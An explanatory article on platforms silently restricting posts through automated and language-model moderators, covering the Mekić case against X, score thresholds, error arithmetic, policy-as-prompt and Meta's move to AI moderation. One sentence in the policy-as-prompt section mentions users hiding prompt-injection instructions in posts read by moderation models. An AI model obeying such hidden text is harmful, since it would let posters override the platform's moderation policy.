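# Notice and appeal when automated moderators silently suppress users' speech

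## What silent suppression is and how a decision can be challenged

Silent suppression, popularly called a "shadow ban", occurs when a platform restricts who can see a post or account without telling the author. Platforms do this when a human or automated moderator judges that a post breaks a rule, and large language models now make a growing share of those judgements. Authors who do not know about a restriction cannot appeal it, so mistakes can go unchallenged.

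On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch doctoral researcher, posted on X (formerly Twitter) about a European proposal against child sexual abuse. He objected that it would mean scanning the chats of hundreds of millions of people to find relatively few criminals, and he linked to a news report whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. According to the Amsterdam district court (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024), X's automated detection system flagged the post as a possible breach of the company's policy against child abuse, and X removed his account and posts from search results. X did not tell him, and his account still worked. He learned of the problem from other users, who, as he told Universiteit Leiden (2025), "couldn't find" him.

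Mekić wrote to X on 13 October and received a stock reply saying that a specialist "may get back to you in select cases". On 16 October X reviewed the post again, concluded that the restriction was unjustified and lifted it after five days, also without telling him. A reply in November referred him to X's privacy policy. X did not identify the post that had set off the restriction until 12 January 2024, in a letter sent on its behalf after he had gone to court. In a separate ruling a day after its first, the Rechtbank Amsterdam (2024) recorded X's description of the restriction: his account was not suggested when people tried to mention it, his posts did not appear in search results, and people who did not follow him did not see his posts in their timelines. The post was a false positive, meaning a post that a platform restricts although it breaks no rule.

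### Forms of restriction

Content moderation is screening what users post against a set of rules and acting on the result. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari, 2023) defines it to include approving and promoting posts as well as removing and hiding them. The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that sets duties of notice, appeal and reporting for online platforms. Its definition of moderation also covers measures that affect the visibility of content, as the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen points out in *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024).

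Platforms can reduce a post's visibility by showing it to fewer people without deleting it, and these reductions can far outnumber deletions. Gillespie (2022), in *Reduction / Borderline Content / Shadowbanning*, quotes a July 2021 Facebook statement on COVID-19 misinformation. Facebook said it had removed over 18 million items since the start of the pandemic, and had labelled and reduced the visibility of more than 167 million.

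Restrictions differ in how easily an author can notice them. From the most obvious to the least, the main forms are these:

| Restriction | What the platform does | What the author can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Suspends or closes the account | Can no longer post |
| Removal | Deletes the post | The post is gone, usually with a message |
| Hidden comment | Hides a reply from others, or moves it behind a "show more replies" prompt | The reply looks normal, but a friend cannot see it or has to click to find it |
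| Exclusion from search | Leaves the account or its posts out of results and suggestions | A search from another account does not find them |
| Exclusion from recommendation | Stops offering the posts to people who do not follow the author | Fewer views from strangers, with no simple test of the cause |
| Lower ranking | Places the post further down in feeds or results | Fewer views, as with any unpopular post |

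In *An end to shadow banning?*, Leerssen (2023) attributes this order to the fact that some measures leave clearer traces than others. A ban or a removal ends all engagement at once. Even if the platform disguises it by leaving the post visible to its author, the author will soon notice the silence and can check by logging out or asking a friend. Visibility reduction leaves some engagement in place, and engagement fluctuates anyway, so it is harder to detect. The argument works best for authors with an audience. As Leerssen acknowledges, someone whose posts rarely get replies could be hidden from everyone else and see little change.

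X had excluded Mekić, who had more than 20,000 followers, from both search and strangers' timelines. He found out because people searched for him, couldn't find him and wrote to him. If X had only kept his posts out of strangers' timelines, probably nobody would have had a reason to write.

### The term "shadow ban"

Silent suppression is older than the term "shadow ban". Samantha Cole traced its history for Vice in 2018 and found a forerunner in early text-based multiplayer games, where "toading" a player removed the flag that identified them to the system, making them invisible to other players. Bulletin boards of the 1980s had a "twit bit" setting that limited a troublesome user's access. A self-described former administrator of one such board remembered a feature called "coventry", which hid a user's messages but let the operator release any worth reading. Rich Kyanka, who founded the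 humour site Something Awful, told Cole that its moderators invented the term "shadow ban" in 2001, used the bans as a joke on people who came to provoke others, and gave them up within a year.

Much of this history rests on memory. The written evidence in Merriam-Webster's *'Shadowban' Emerges from the Dark* starts only in the early 2010s, with a 2012 news report on Reddit. There the word had its original, complete sense: the user could post and browse as usual, but nobody else saw the posts. Reddit went on using the measure in that form, and Suchow and colleagues give the usual reason for it, which is that people who learn of a ban can open a new account and carry on. (Most of the Reddit users who suspected a shadow ban were wrong.)

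Leerssen finds that "shadow banning" now mostly refers to the milder practice of leaving posts out of search or ranking them lower. Researchers have adopted the wider sense too. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan's *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) defines it as limiting the visibility of some users without their knowledge.

The two senses of "shadow banning" conflicted in a public dispute in July 2018. After Vice News reported that Twitter was restricting the visibility of prominent Republicans, President Trump accused the company of shadow banning them. A Twitter spokesman quoted by Fortune (2018) denied that the company shadow banned users, but acknowledged in the next sentence that some accounts were not "automatically populating in our search box". Twitter blamed a bug that had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts regardless of their politics, and Trump offered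 no evidence of a political motive.

Two Twitter executives, Vijaya Gadde and Kayvon Beykpour, then published a longer statement, which the blog post *Twitter and Shadow Banning* (2018) excerpts. They took shadow banning to mean deliberately making a post "undiscoverable to everyone" but its author, without the author's knowledge, and wrote, "We do not shadow ban." They added that Twitter did rank tweets and search results, and that people might have to visit the profile of an account they followed to find its tweets.

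Whether the denial is true depends on how shadow banning is defined. A post at the bottom of every feed is still discoverable, and a post that only followers can see is not hidden from everyone. X shadow banned Mekić by the researchers' definition but not by the 2018 one, because his followers could still see his posts. Gillespie, who credits the point to the communication scholar Kelley Cotter, warns that critics who use the term may let a company truthfully deny the old practice while admitting elsewhere to policies that reduce reach.

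Companies have since become more open about those policies. In a November 2023 email on the Mekić case, X described its enforcement philosophy as "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach" and explained that it makes posts that violate its rules less discoverable. But an author who reads a general policy still does not know whether the platform has applied it to a particular post. The definition of silent suppression therefore depends on what the platform told the author, regardless of whether it hid the post completely or only reduced its reach. The preamble to the DSA uses "shadow banning" in the old, narrow sense, but Leerssen notes that this matters little in law because the Act's duty to inform authors also covers reduced visibility.

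### From judgement to public reporting

A decision that an author can fully challenge passes through seven steps.

1. Judgement: someone or something assesses the post. This may be a human reviewer, a classifier (a model trained to output a score for how likely a post is to break a given rule), or a language-model moderator, which is a large language model that receives a policy and a post and decides whether the post breaks the policy.
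2. Restriction: the platform applies one of the measures in the table above.
3. Notice: the platform sends the author a message that it has imposed a restriction.
4. Explanation: the platform gives its grounds, such as the rule, the facts it relied on and the part that automation played.
5. Appeal: the author asks the platform to reconsider.
6. Outside review: somebody independent of the platform examines the decision. This can be a court, or in the EU an out-of-court dispute body, which holds a certificate under the DSA to review moderation decisions but cannot bind the platform.
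7. Public reporting: the platform publishes records or totals of its decisions, so that people other than the author can examine them.

Contestability is the degree to which an affected person can learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected. EU law combines notice and explanation in one message, the statement of reasons, which must also include the ways to challenge the decision. Notice and explanation are still separate functions, since an author who receives notice without an explanation can at least demand reasons. Leerssen describes shadow banning as secrecy about what the platform has done, which comes before any question of why.

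Without notice, an author gets an explanation only through luck or persistence. Mekić was lucky to have attentive followers and persistent enough to sue, but he was still fighting over the details years later. On 14 April 2026, the appeal court ordered X to give him extensive access to the personal data behind the restriction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered X to disclose user data* (2026). X had released notes from its internal moderation system with large parts blacked out as trade secrets. The judges read the full text and rejected most of X's trade-secret claims, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026).

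Users can appeal a decision only if they know about it, and outside review requires proof that the platform made it. Exclusion from search is fairly easy to prove because anyone can run the search, but Leerssen expects users to struggle to meet the burden of proof when a platform has only ranked their posts lower.

Silent suppression also makes public reporting less reliable. The EU's public database of moderation decisions is made up of the statements of reasons that platforms issue. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million of these statements from eight very large platforms. Such a count misses any restriction for which the platform issues no statement. Error rates based on appeals are also distorted, because a mistake that nobody could appeal is counted the same way as a correct decision that nobody disputed.

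YouTube's treatment of advertising income shows how much can change once authors know about a decision. Creators usually could not tell whether YouTube had cut off advertising on a particular video, because their payment statements gave no breakdown by video. After the company began to show each video's advertising status in 2018, creators criticised the decisions as inconsistent and discriminatory, Leerssen recounts, and some moved to other platforms or sources of income.

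Some errors can be corrected even if the author is never notified. X reversed its own mistake about Mekić's post, and regulators, auditors and researchers with access to a platform's data can find errors that no author has reported. But these checks depend on the platform's initiative or on what outsiders choose to examine, and the author has no say in either.

### Suppression and ordinary ranking

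Most posts with few readers have not been restricted. Platforms choose and order posts for each user by predicted interest, which is called content curation. In *Shadow banning*, Martínez Elebi and Cortés Roshdestvensky distinguish curation from moderation but stress that it too can amplify or reduce the reach of speech. An author therefore has no baseline to compare with. As Gillespie puts it, there is no "normal" reach, because the audience for a post depends on who saw it early, what it competed with and what else was in the news that day.

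Leerssen proposes a workable distinction between ordinary ranking and visibility reduction. A ranking system first scores each post's relevance by the engagement it expects, and a visibility reduction is a later adjustment to that score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post about garden hoses scores 0.2 because few people care about the subject. A post about vaccines scores 0.8, but a classifier marks it as misleading, so the platform multiplies its score by a quarter. Both posts enter the feed at 0.2, and both authors see low view counts. The platform has restricted only the vaccine post, and the evidence for this, the score before and after the adjustment, is in its own systems.

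Gillespie would define moderation more broadly, to include Facebook's ranking of news below posts from friends and its tests of showing less political content to everyone. These choices shape what people see as surely as demoting a single post does. Leerssen concedes that the narrower definition misses this kind of power. That definition is still more useful for notice and appeal, because an author can contest a judgement about a post, but an individual appeal is poorly suited to challenging a formula that treats all political posts alike.

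The hardest cases to classify fall between ranking and restriction. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, and Facebook demotes clickbait that it allows people to post. These measures reduce the reach of posts that the platform has singled out, so they are restrictions under the score test. But the platform can call them ranking, and the label matters because EU law requires a statement of reasons only when the platform acts against a post as illegal or contrary to its terms.

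## How automated moderators reduce the reach of a post

Automated moderators reduce a post's reach in four steps. A classifier or language model assesses the post, software compares the result with a threshold, it attaches an internal label, and the search and ranking systems treat the labelled post differently. One flagged post can lead to restrictions on a whole account, as happened to Mekić. All four steps can run without anyone reading the post or writing to its author.

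### From score to restriction

A classifier returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, and the platform decides in advance what each range of scores will lead to. An invented rule for posts about health might look like this:

| Score | Internal label | What the platform does |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | Nothing |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | "Probably misleading" | Halves the post's reach |
| Above 0.9 | "Misleading" | Removes the post |

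Under this rule, a post that scores 0.45 circulates freely, one that scores 0.7 loses half its readers, and one that scores 0.95 disappears. If the platform lowered the first threshold to 0.4, the post at 0.45 would also lose half its readers, even though neither the post nor the written policy had changed. Authors normally see none of this, but X has a tool that shows labels to users.

Outsiders can find out the cut-off scores that some automated moderators use, but not others. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares several moderation systems that platforms can adopt. Google's ShieldGemma returns the probability that a post breaks a written policy and counts anything above 0.5 as a violation. OpenAI's Omni-Moderation also returns probabilities, for categories such as hate and harassment, but outsiders cannot see the score at which a post is restricted.

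Platforms require less certainty to reduce a post's reach than to remove it because they treat a wrongful reduction as less harmful. The post stays up, and followers may still see it. The invented thresholds above follow from invented amounts of harm. Suppose that a rule-breaking post does 10 units of harm if the platform leaves it alone, that halving its reach prevents 5 of them, and that removing it prevents all 10. Removing an innocent post does 50 units of harm, while halving its reach does 5. On average, halving a post's reach then prevents more harm than it causes if the probability that the post breaks the rule is above 0.5. Removal becomes the better choice above 0.9. At exactly 0.9, each measure prevents an average of 4 more units of harm than it causes.

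This result assumes that losing half an audience does a tenth of the harm of removal. If it did half the harm, or 25 units, both thresholds would move to about 0.83, and reduction would not be the best choice at any score. So a platform that reduces reach on weak evidence is assuming that losing half an audience does less than half the harm of removal.

A lower threshold also leads to more mistakes. Even if the scores are accurate probabilities, four in ten posts that score 0.6 break no rule, but the platform still reduces their reach.

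### How small error rates add up

Most posts break no rule, so even a low error rate can affect many innocent authors. Suppose a platform has 100 million posts, of which 1 million (1%) break a rule. If its system restricts 90% of these and 0.5% of the rest, it restricts 900,000 posts correctly and 495,000 wrongly. Its precision, the share of restricted posts that did break a rule, is about 65% (900,000 out of 1,395,000).

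The table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same.

| Invented case | Correct restrictions | Wrong restrictions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 900,000 | 495,000 | 65% |
| System wrongly flags 0.25% instead of 0.5% | 900,000 | 247,500 | 78% |
| System catches every violation | 1,000,000 | 495,000 | 67% |
| Only 0.29% of posts break the rule | 261,000 | 498,550 | 34% |

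Catching every violation barely improves precision, because the 495,000 false positives remain. Halving the false-positive rate helps much more. In the last row, violations are far rarer but the number of false positives hardly changes, which is why the same system can do well against common violations and badly against rare ones.

The reported error rate also depends on the denominator. In the first case, the platform could truthfully report either that it wrongly restricts fewer than 0.5% of all posts or that more than a third of its restrictions are wrong.

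### Writing the policy into the prompt

A classifier learns a policy from examples. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual process, in which staff write guidelines, human annotators label posts according to them, and engineers train a model on the labelled posts. If the guidelines change, the old labels no longer match them, and relabelling the posts is often impractical.

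When a platform uses a language model as a moderator, it puts its policy into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the post. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this "policy-as-prompt". The platform can change the policy by editing the prompt, without retraining the model.

A few sentences of instructions can greatly change which posts a model removes. *Alignment Inertia* (2026), an audit of how far such instructions override what models learned in training, includes two policies on hate speech. The permissive policy requires the model to remove a post only if it explicitly dehumanises people over a characteristic such as race or religion, and allows slurs without that intent. The restrictive policy requires it to remove any slur regardless of intent, and adds "When in doubt, remove." A post that quotes a slur to complain about it should therefore stay up under the permissive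 policy but be removed under the restrictive one.

Both prompts ask for a single word, REMOVE or ALLOW. This leaves the platform without a score to compare with a threshold, so it has to state in the prompt how much doubt it will tolerate, as the restrictive prompt does. Developers can also get a score from a language model. ShieldGemma, for instance, calculates its probability from how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No".

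Unlike ordinary classifiers, language models can also write out a reason. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. A notice to the post's author could include that explanation, though it may not give the real reason for the decision.

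The flexibility of prompts has a drawback, because models also react to edits that were not meant to change the policy. Palla and colleagues tested this with 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music platform, which moderators had labelled by category. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the same policy. A version with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing were both about 79% accurate, with no statistically significant difference, but they led to different decisions on some of the same texts. A platform that checked only average accuracy would see no change after such an edit, while some authors would lose posts that the earlier version had allowed.

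The playlist requests are short and unlike most social media posts, and GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, so the size of the effect may differ on social media or with newer models. Whatever its size, the effect makes appeals harder. Palla and colleagues point out that when a decision is wrong, it is hard to tell whether the cause was the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or both. They propose that platforms keep a "prompt genealogy", a record of each change to a prompt and the reason for it. With this record, an appeal reviewer could at least see which wording applied when the decision was made.

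Neumann and colleagues add that the platform's policy is often only one layer of the instructions given to a model. The model gives priority to its developer's instructions, so a moderation policy that conflicts with them may not take full effect. Users can also try prompt injection, which means hiding text in a post that the model will treat as an instruction. Neumann and colleagues conclude that language models should only assist human moderators, because a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. This argument would hold even if the models made fewer mistakes than people.

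### Accuracy tests

The largest recent test suggests that hate speech is too rare, and too similar to ordinary rudeness, for a fully automated system to handle well. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets, across eight languages and four countries, from all 375 million public tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022. Three people annotated each sampled tweet using Twitter's own definition of hate speech. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful (last row of the table above). Many benchmarks have a much higher share of hateful posts, which makes a system's precision look better than it would be on a real platform.

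For each language, the researchers took the best of several widely used classifiers and tested it at every threshold. No threshold gave both high precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and high recall (the share of hateful tweets that are flagged). About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores. If a platform restricted all of those high-scoring tweets, one in 22 of them would be hateful, on these averages.

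GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, had the same problem. Given no examples to learn from, it caught a large share of the hateful tweets only by flagging many harmless ones. Newer models may do better, and a more detailed policy might help, because accuracy in the playlist test rose on average as the policy text grew more detailed. But some of the difficulty lies in the task, since even the human annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful.

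Most of the false positives were tweets that used crude or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it, so people who report abuse against themselves also risk being wrongly flagged.

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose which posts human reviewers see first. They also suggest reducing the visibility of posts to limit exposure to hate while preserving free expression. This is reasonable for posts that a person has checked, but a platform that relied on the scores alone would mostly reduce the reach of posts that aren't hateful.

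Twitter's failure to act on hate speech was at least as serious. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they were posted. A platform that raised its thresholds to protect innocent authors would leave even more hate speech online.

Some communities have reclaimed slurs that others use against them, so the same word can express either solidarity or contempt. Chance and Chang tested eight systems, four built for moderation and four general-purpose models, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the affected community had annotated each post. The researchers measured the systems' agreement with these annotations using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. They did worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where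 nearly every score was below zero and the best was 0.04.

One of the systems, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Its developers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, so the test was a poor fit, but a platform that used it on posts would get the same result. The sample was also small, and the general-purpose models, which included GPT-4o and small versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, were old by the time the study appeared in November 2026. The results are therefore better evidence that this type of mistake occurs than of how often the newest systems make it.

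In the same study, Chance and Chang tested whether a clearer policy would help by adding a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average violation probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The system wrongly flagged fewer posts but became more likely to miss real abuse, much as if the platform had raised the threshold. When the researchers added definitions for Llama 3 and WildChat, another general-purpose model, most of the decisions that changed got worse.

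An older classifier, toxic-bert, showed a similar bias against a dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that it gave text in African-American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in Standard American English. Applying the same threshold to everyone can therefore suppress a post in one dialect but not the other. Under the invented rule above, a harmless post that scored 0.3 in standard English would keep its full reach, while a dialect version that scored 1.8 times as high, at 0.54, would lose half its readers.

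Accuracy also varies by language. Tonneau and colleagues found the weakest results for non-European languages, but English also did worse than several other European languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on language and moderation, describes AfriHate, a hate speech dataset in fifteen African languages, annotated by native speakers. Models' performance on it depended heavily on the language. The review also finds that most safety tests include no text that mixes languages, such as Hindi with English, although people in multilingual societies routinely write that way. A platform's published accuracy figures may therefore not measure accuracy on the posts these users write.

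Press accounts of Meta's new systems list better handling of satire among the advantages of language models, but they give no error rate for it. Classifiers had trouble with quoted hate speech, and satire is probably hard for a similar reason, since satirists also repeat words that would break the rule if they were sincere.

### Meta's move to language models

According to Neumann and colleagues, classifiers are the first line of moderation at TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and X, and people mostly handle edge cases, appeals and labelling training data. Tonneau and colleagues cite TikTok's cut of hundreds of jobs in 2024 as one example of platforms replacing human review with automation. Neumann and colleagues wrote in mid-2026 that cost, bias and weaker performance outside English had kept platforms from widely deploying language models to moderate independently. By then, Meta, which owns Facebook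 and Instagram, was moving faster than this suggests.

In May 2025, Meta reported that language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, according to the US radio station WYSU (2025). On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified these systems as built on large language models.

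Meta reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as its review teams while making over 60% fewer mistakes, and stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught before. Scams and solicitation are easier to judge than hate speech or satire, since a fake login page is fraudulent regardless of who posts it. The systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from about 80 languages before, but Meta gave no accuracy figures by language.

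Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to compare each AI system with its most experienced reviewers and to deploy it only after it had consistently done better than existing methods. The company also promised that people would still make the final decision when users appealed the disabling of their accounts. Meta made no such promise about appeals against the removal or demotion of a single post, though it said users could still appeal.

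Three months later, in June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a summary in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. These shares cover only work that used to go to people and exclude the many posts that classifiers were already handling alone.

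The newspaper's sources expected the change to save billions of dollars a year and described it mainly as a way to help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta disputed this and cited quality, saying its tests since March showed that language models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations.

Those percentages are relative to a human error rate that the press accounts do not give. If reviewers were wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases, the models would be wrong in 87. The accounts also do not separate false positives from missed violations. Suppose both improvements applied in full to the invented platform above, with its false positives falling by 13%. The platform would correctly restrict 990,000 posts, and its precision would rise from 65% to about 70%, but it would still wrongly restrict about 431,000 posts.

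Some Meta employees thought the company was rolling out AI moderation too fast and without adequate measures of the models' performance. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* describes an insider's complaint that the models still "remove or shadow-ban harmless content" with too little oversight. Meta rejected the criticism. The accounts are anonymous and include no numbers, so they can't establish how often the mistakes happen, but they do show that people inside the company believed its language models were silently suppressing harmless posts.

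Meta was also changing the model itself. It had used Google's Gemini for moderation, then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. The models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions, so they may have learned the reviewers' mistakes too. Switching models can change decisions even if the policy stays the same, and test results for one model do not necessarily apply to its successor. In October 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, announced research on how platforms should use language models (*Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, 2026).

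Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision in the first half of 2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Social Media Today quotes Meta as giving more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. Meta also credits language models with reducing adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026.

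The precision figures cover decisions by people, classifiers and language models together, so they can't show whether the language models caused the improvement. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company estimates these figures by having reviewers check samples of restricted posts against its own policies. The estimates therefore also depend on the reviewers' judgement.

Meta's other headline figure has a much larger denominator. The company reported that in the third quarter of 2025 it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram. If the total were 200 billion, a rate just below that limit would mean almost 200 million wrongful removals in three months. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) also discloses that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

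Neither figure settles the employees' complaint about invisible posts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) defines a false positive as an item that breaks no rule and that the company "incorrectly removed". The definition excludes harmless posts that Meta left online but kept out of search or recommendations.

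## How users infer that they have been suppressed

Users who receive no notice have to infer a restriction from its effects. They see engagement fall, look themselves up from a second account, or compare a post that did badly with similar posts that did well. Checking from a second account can reveal some restrictions, such as exclusion from search. A drop in engagement or a difference between similar posts can justify a suspicion but rarely a firm conclusion.

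### How many people suspect a shadow ban

The best-known figures come from Gabriel Nicholas's 2022 survey for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital-rights organisation. Of 1,006 social media users, 9.2% reported that a platform had shadow banned them, according to Inforrm (2022), the blog of the International Forum for Responsible Media. MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* adds that the figure covers the past year, and gives shares of 8.1% for Facebook users, 4.1% for Twitter, 3.8% for Instagram and 3.2% for TikTok.

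Rekdal, in *What Is a Shadowban and Why Does It Matter?*, gives a larger sample for the same survey, with 274 of 1,205 users (23%) believing that a platform had shadow banned them. This probably does not conflict with the earlier figure. The questionnaire (CDT, 2022) set a quota of 300 people who had known or suspected a shadow ban in the past year, probably because the researchers wanted extra people with this experience to ask about it in detail.

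The 9.2% measures suspicion, so the true rate of silent suppression could be higher or lower. Respondents qualified if they had "known" that a platform was blocking their profile or posts without telling them, or if they merely "had a feeling or suspected" it. Anyone who had not noticed a restriction would have answered no. The questions described posts as "blocked from public view or from other users' feeds", which does not clearly include posts that a platform only ranks lower. The survey also predates the move to language-model moderators.

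CDT asked people who believed they had been shadow banned what first made them realise or suspect it, and let them choose up to two signs. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) reports that the most common sign was a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%). The two-point difference means little because the group included only 274 people.

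### What each check can show

The Conversation advises readers who suspect a shadow ban to compare the post's engagement with what they normally get. In a Time magazine article that Rekdal quotes, a TikTok user made this comparison in 2020 after sharing videos of Black Lives Matter protests. When the user returned to other material, views fell from thousands or even hundreds of thousands per video to barely 1,000. The user said it was "kind of hard to see it as anything but shadow banning".

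Nicholas (2022) writes in *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* that TikTok showed Black Lives Matter activists' videos far less often at the height of the protests, though the company blamed a technical glitch. The activists could not tell from their view counts whether the cause was a deliberate restriction, a glitch, or an audience that had come for protest videos and wanted nothing else.

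A drop in engagement is weak evidence of suppression because ordinary posts so often do badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform restricts 20 of every 1,000 posts, and that 80% of the restricted posts and 20% of the others get less than half of their author's usual views. A drop that sharp then affects 16 restricted posts and 196 unrestricted ones, so users who blamed a restriction for it would be right about 8% of the time (16 out of 212). A long run of poor results is better evidence, but a change to the ranking formula or a loss of interest among followers can also reduce views for months.

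Users can check from a second account whether other people see their posts, because their own screens may look normal even if a platform has hidden those posts. Meta holds a patent, granted in 2015, on a way of continuing to show a blocked comment to the person who wrote it, though a spokesperson told Nicholas that the company's patents do not necessarily cover technology it uses. If several unconnected accounts search for a public profile by its exact name and cannot find it, the user has good evidence of exclusion from search, although a bug could have the same effect.

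This check fails for many other restrictions. A post's absence from one person's feed is weak evidence of suppression, because platforms choose posts for each user separately. A post that appears in search results may still be ranked lower elsewhere. The result can also depend on who checks, since a friend who followed Mekić could still have seen his posts and concluded that nothing was wrong.

Users also infer suppression by comparing posts. Ibrahim and Girmay cite interview studies in which people treated a gap in views between similar posts as definitive proof of suppression. But two posts are rarely similar enough to prove this. Most TikTok views come from a feed that recommends videos to people who do not follow the creator, so even follower count is a poor guide to how many views a video should get. Researchers can make the same mistake on a larger scale. Ibrahim and Girmay found an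 apparent gap in reach between political camps in their own data, but it disappeared when they compared whole accounts instead of counting every hourly reading as separate evidence.

An author cannot learn from any of these checks which rule the platform applied, or whether a person, a classifier or a language model made the decision.

### How users explain what they see

Sarah Myers West, a researcher at New York University's AI Now Institute, surveyed people who had experienced content moderation in the run-up to the 2016 US election. Myers West told Rekdal that some of them counted an unexplained loss of followers as moderation. A common theory was that platforms wanted to suppress their opinions. Others suspected that hostile users had coordinated reports against their posts to limit their reach, and some had no theory and just wanted to know what to do differently. Because everyone surveyed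 had already experienced moderation, the results can't show how common these theories are among users in general.

In *The shadow banning controversy*, Savolainen (2022) analysed users' discussions of shadow banning, which she describes as a "potentially non-existing" form of moderation. She calls the beliefs in these discussions "algorithmic folklore", meaning stories about moderation systems that people pass on informally and that may conflict with official accounts. Her method can show what people believe without settling whether the restrictions they describe are real.

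Some groups of users test whether they have been suppressed. Daniel Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed and interviewed users of different races, genders and sexual orientations about what had happened to their posts. According to the University of Michigan, the researchers' university, participants checked each other's suspicions and shared the results, which the researchers call "collaborative algorithm investigation". Checking through other people's accounts is better than watching one's own view counts, but it is still unreliable if the testers all follow one another.

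Denials by platforms make these beliefs harder to correct. In 2020 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, said, "Shadowbanning is not a thing." Kelley Cotter quoted him in the title of a 2023 paper on what she calls "black box gaslighting". *Dialing it Back* (Kojah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that such gaslighting is possible because outsiders cannot inspect a platform's systems, so the platform can lead users to believe that it did nothing and that their posts failed for lack of appeal. The charge fits only if the platform did restrict the post, since a user whose post was simply unpopular may receive the same denial and it would be true.

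A platform's design partly determines how much users have to guess. For *(In)visible moderation* (2022), Thach, Mayworm and colleagues spent five weeks observing a Reddit forum for transgender users and several kinds of streams on Twitch, a live video platform. On Twitch, viewers could watch moderators remove messages from the live chat, and some streamers reviewed ban appeals on air. Reddit's tools hid removals from users unless a moderator posted an explanation.

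Complaints are another source of evidence, but they reveal little silent suppression. *Complaints about content moderation procedures on social media* (Silva, Gertrudes and colleagues, 2024), a Google-funded study by researchers at the Brazilian institute IRIS, collected 1,081 complaints about five platforms from a Brazilian consumer website. Of these, 449 concerned moderation, including 244 about how platforms had handled the removal of posts or the suspension of accounts. Among these 244, the most common grievance was an inadequate justification (52%), followed by an unanswered appeal (23%). Only 9%, or about 22 complaints, came from people who had received no notice and discovered the removal themselves.

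The IRIS researchers separately counted about 21 problems with recommendation or reach. People can complain only about suppression they have noticed or suspect, so these low numbers do not show that silent suppression is rare. The researchers also could not check whether the complaints were justified, because they did not have the platforms' records.

### Effects on speech, income and trust

*How Do Users Experience Moderation?* (Ma, You and colleagues, 2023) reviews 42 studies and describes three stages in how people respond to moderation: an immediate emotion, an opinion about what happened, and a change in behaviour. Users who wrongly believe that a platform has suppressed their post could respond in the same way, so the effects they report can be real even if no suppression occurred.

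Suchow and colleagues point out that people who think a platform is biased against their group may censor themselves by avoiding certain subjects, even if the platform has no such policy. Ibrahim and Girmay cite several studies of TikTok creators who suspected that the platform penalised posts about marginalised identities or unpopular politics, and who changed what they posted to test or avoid the penalty.

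Many creators continue to discuss a subject but respell or replace words that they expect an automated moderator to penalise. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes this practice, known as "algospeak", as a way of resisting shadow bans. Algospeak may reduce creators' reach further, since people who search for the usual spelling may not find the post, and a creator could mistake this loss of reach for more suppression.

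Lower reach can also cost creators money. According to the same study, TikTok's creator fund was open only to people with at least 10,000 followers and 100,000 views, so a creator near the minimum could lose access if their views fell. The loss would be the same whether the platform had restricted the videos or viewers had lost interest.

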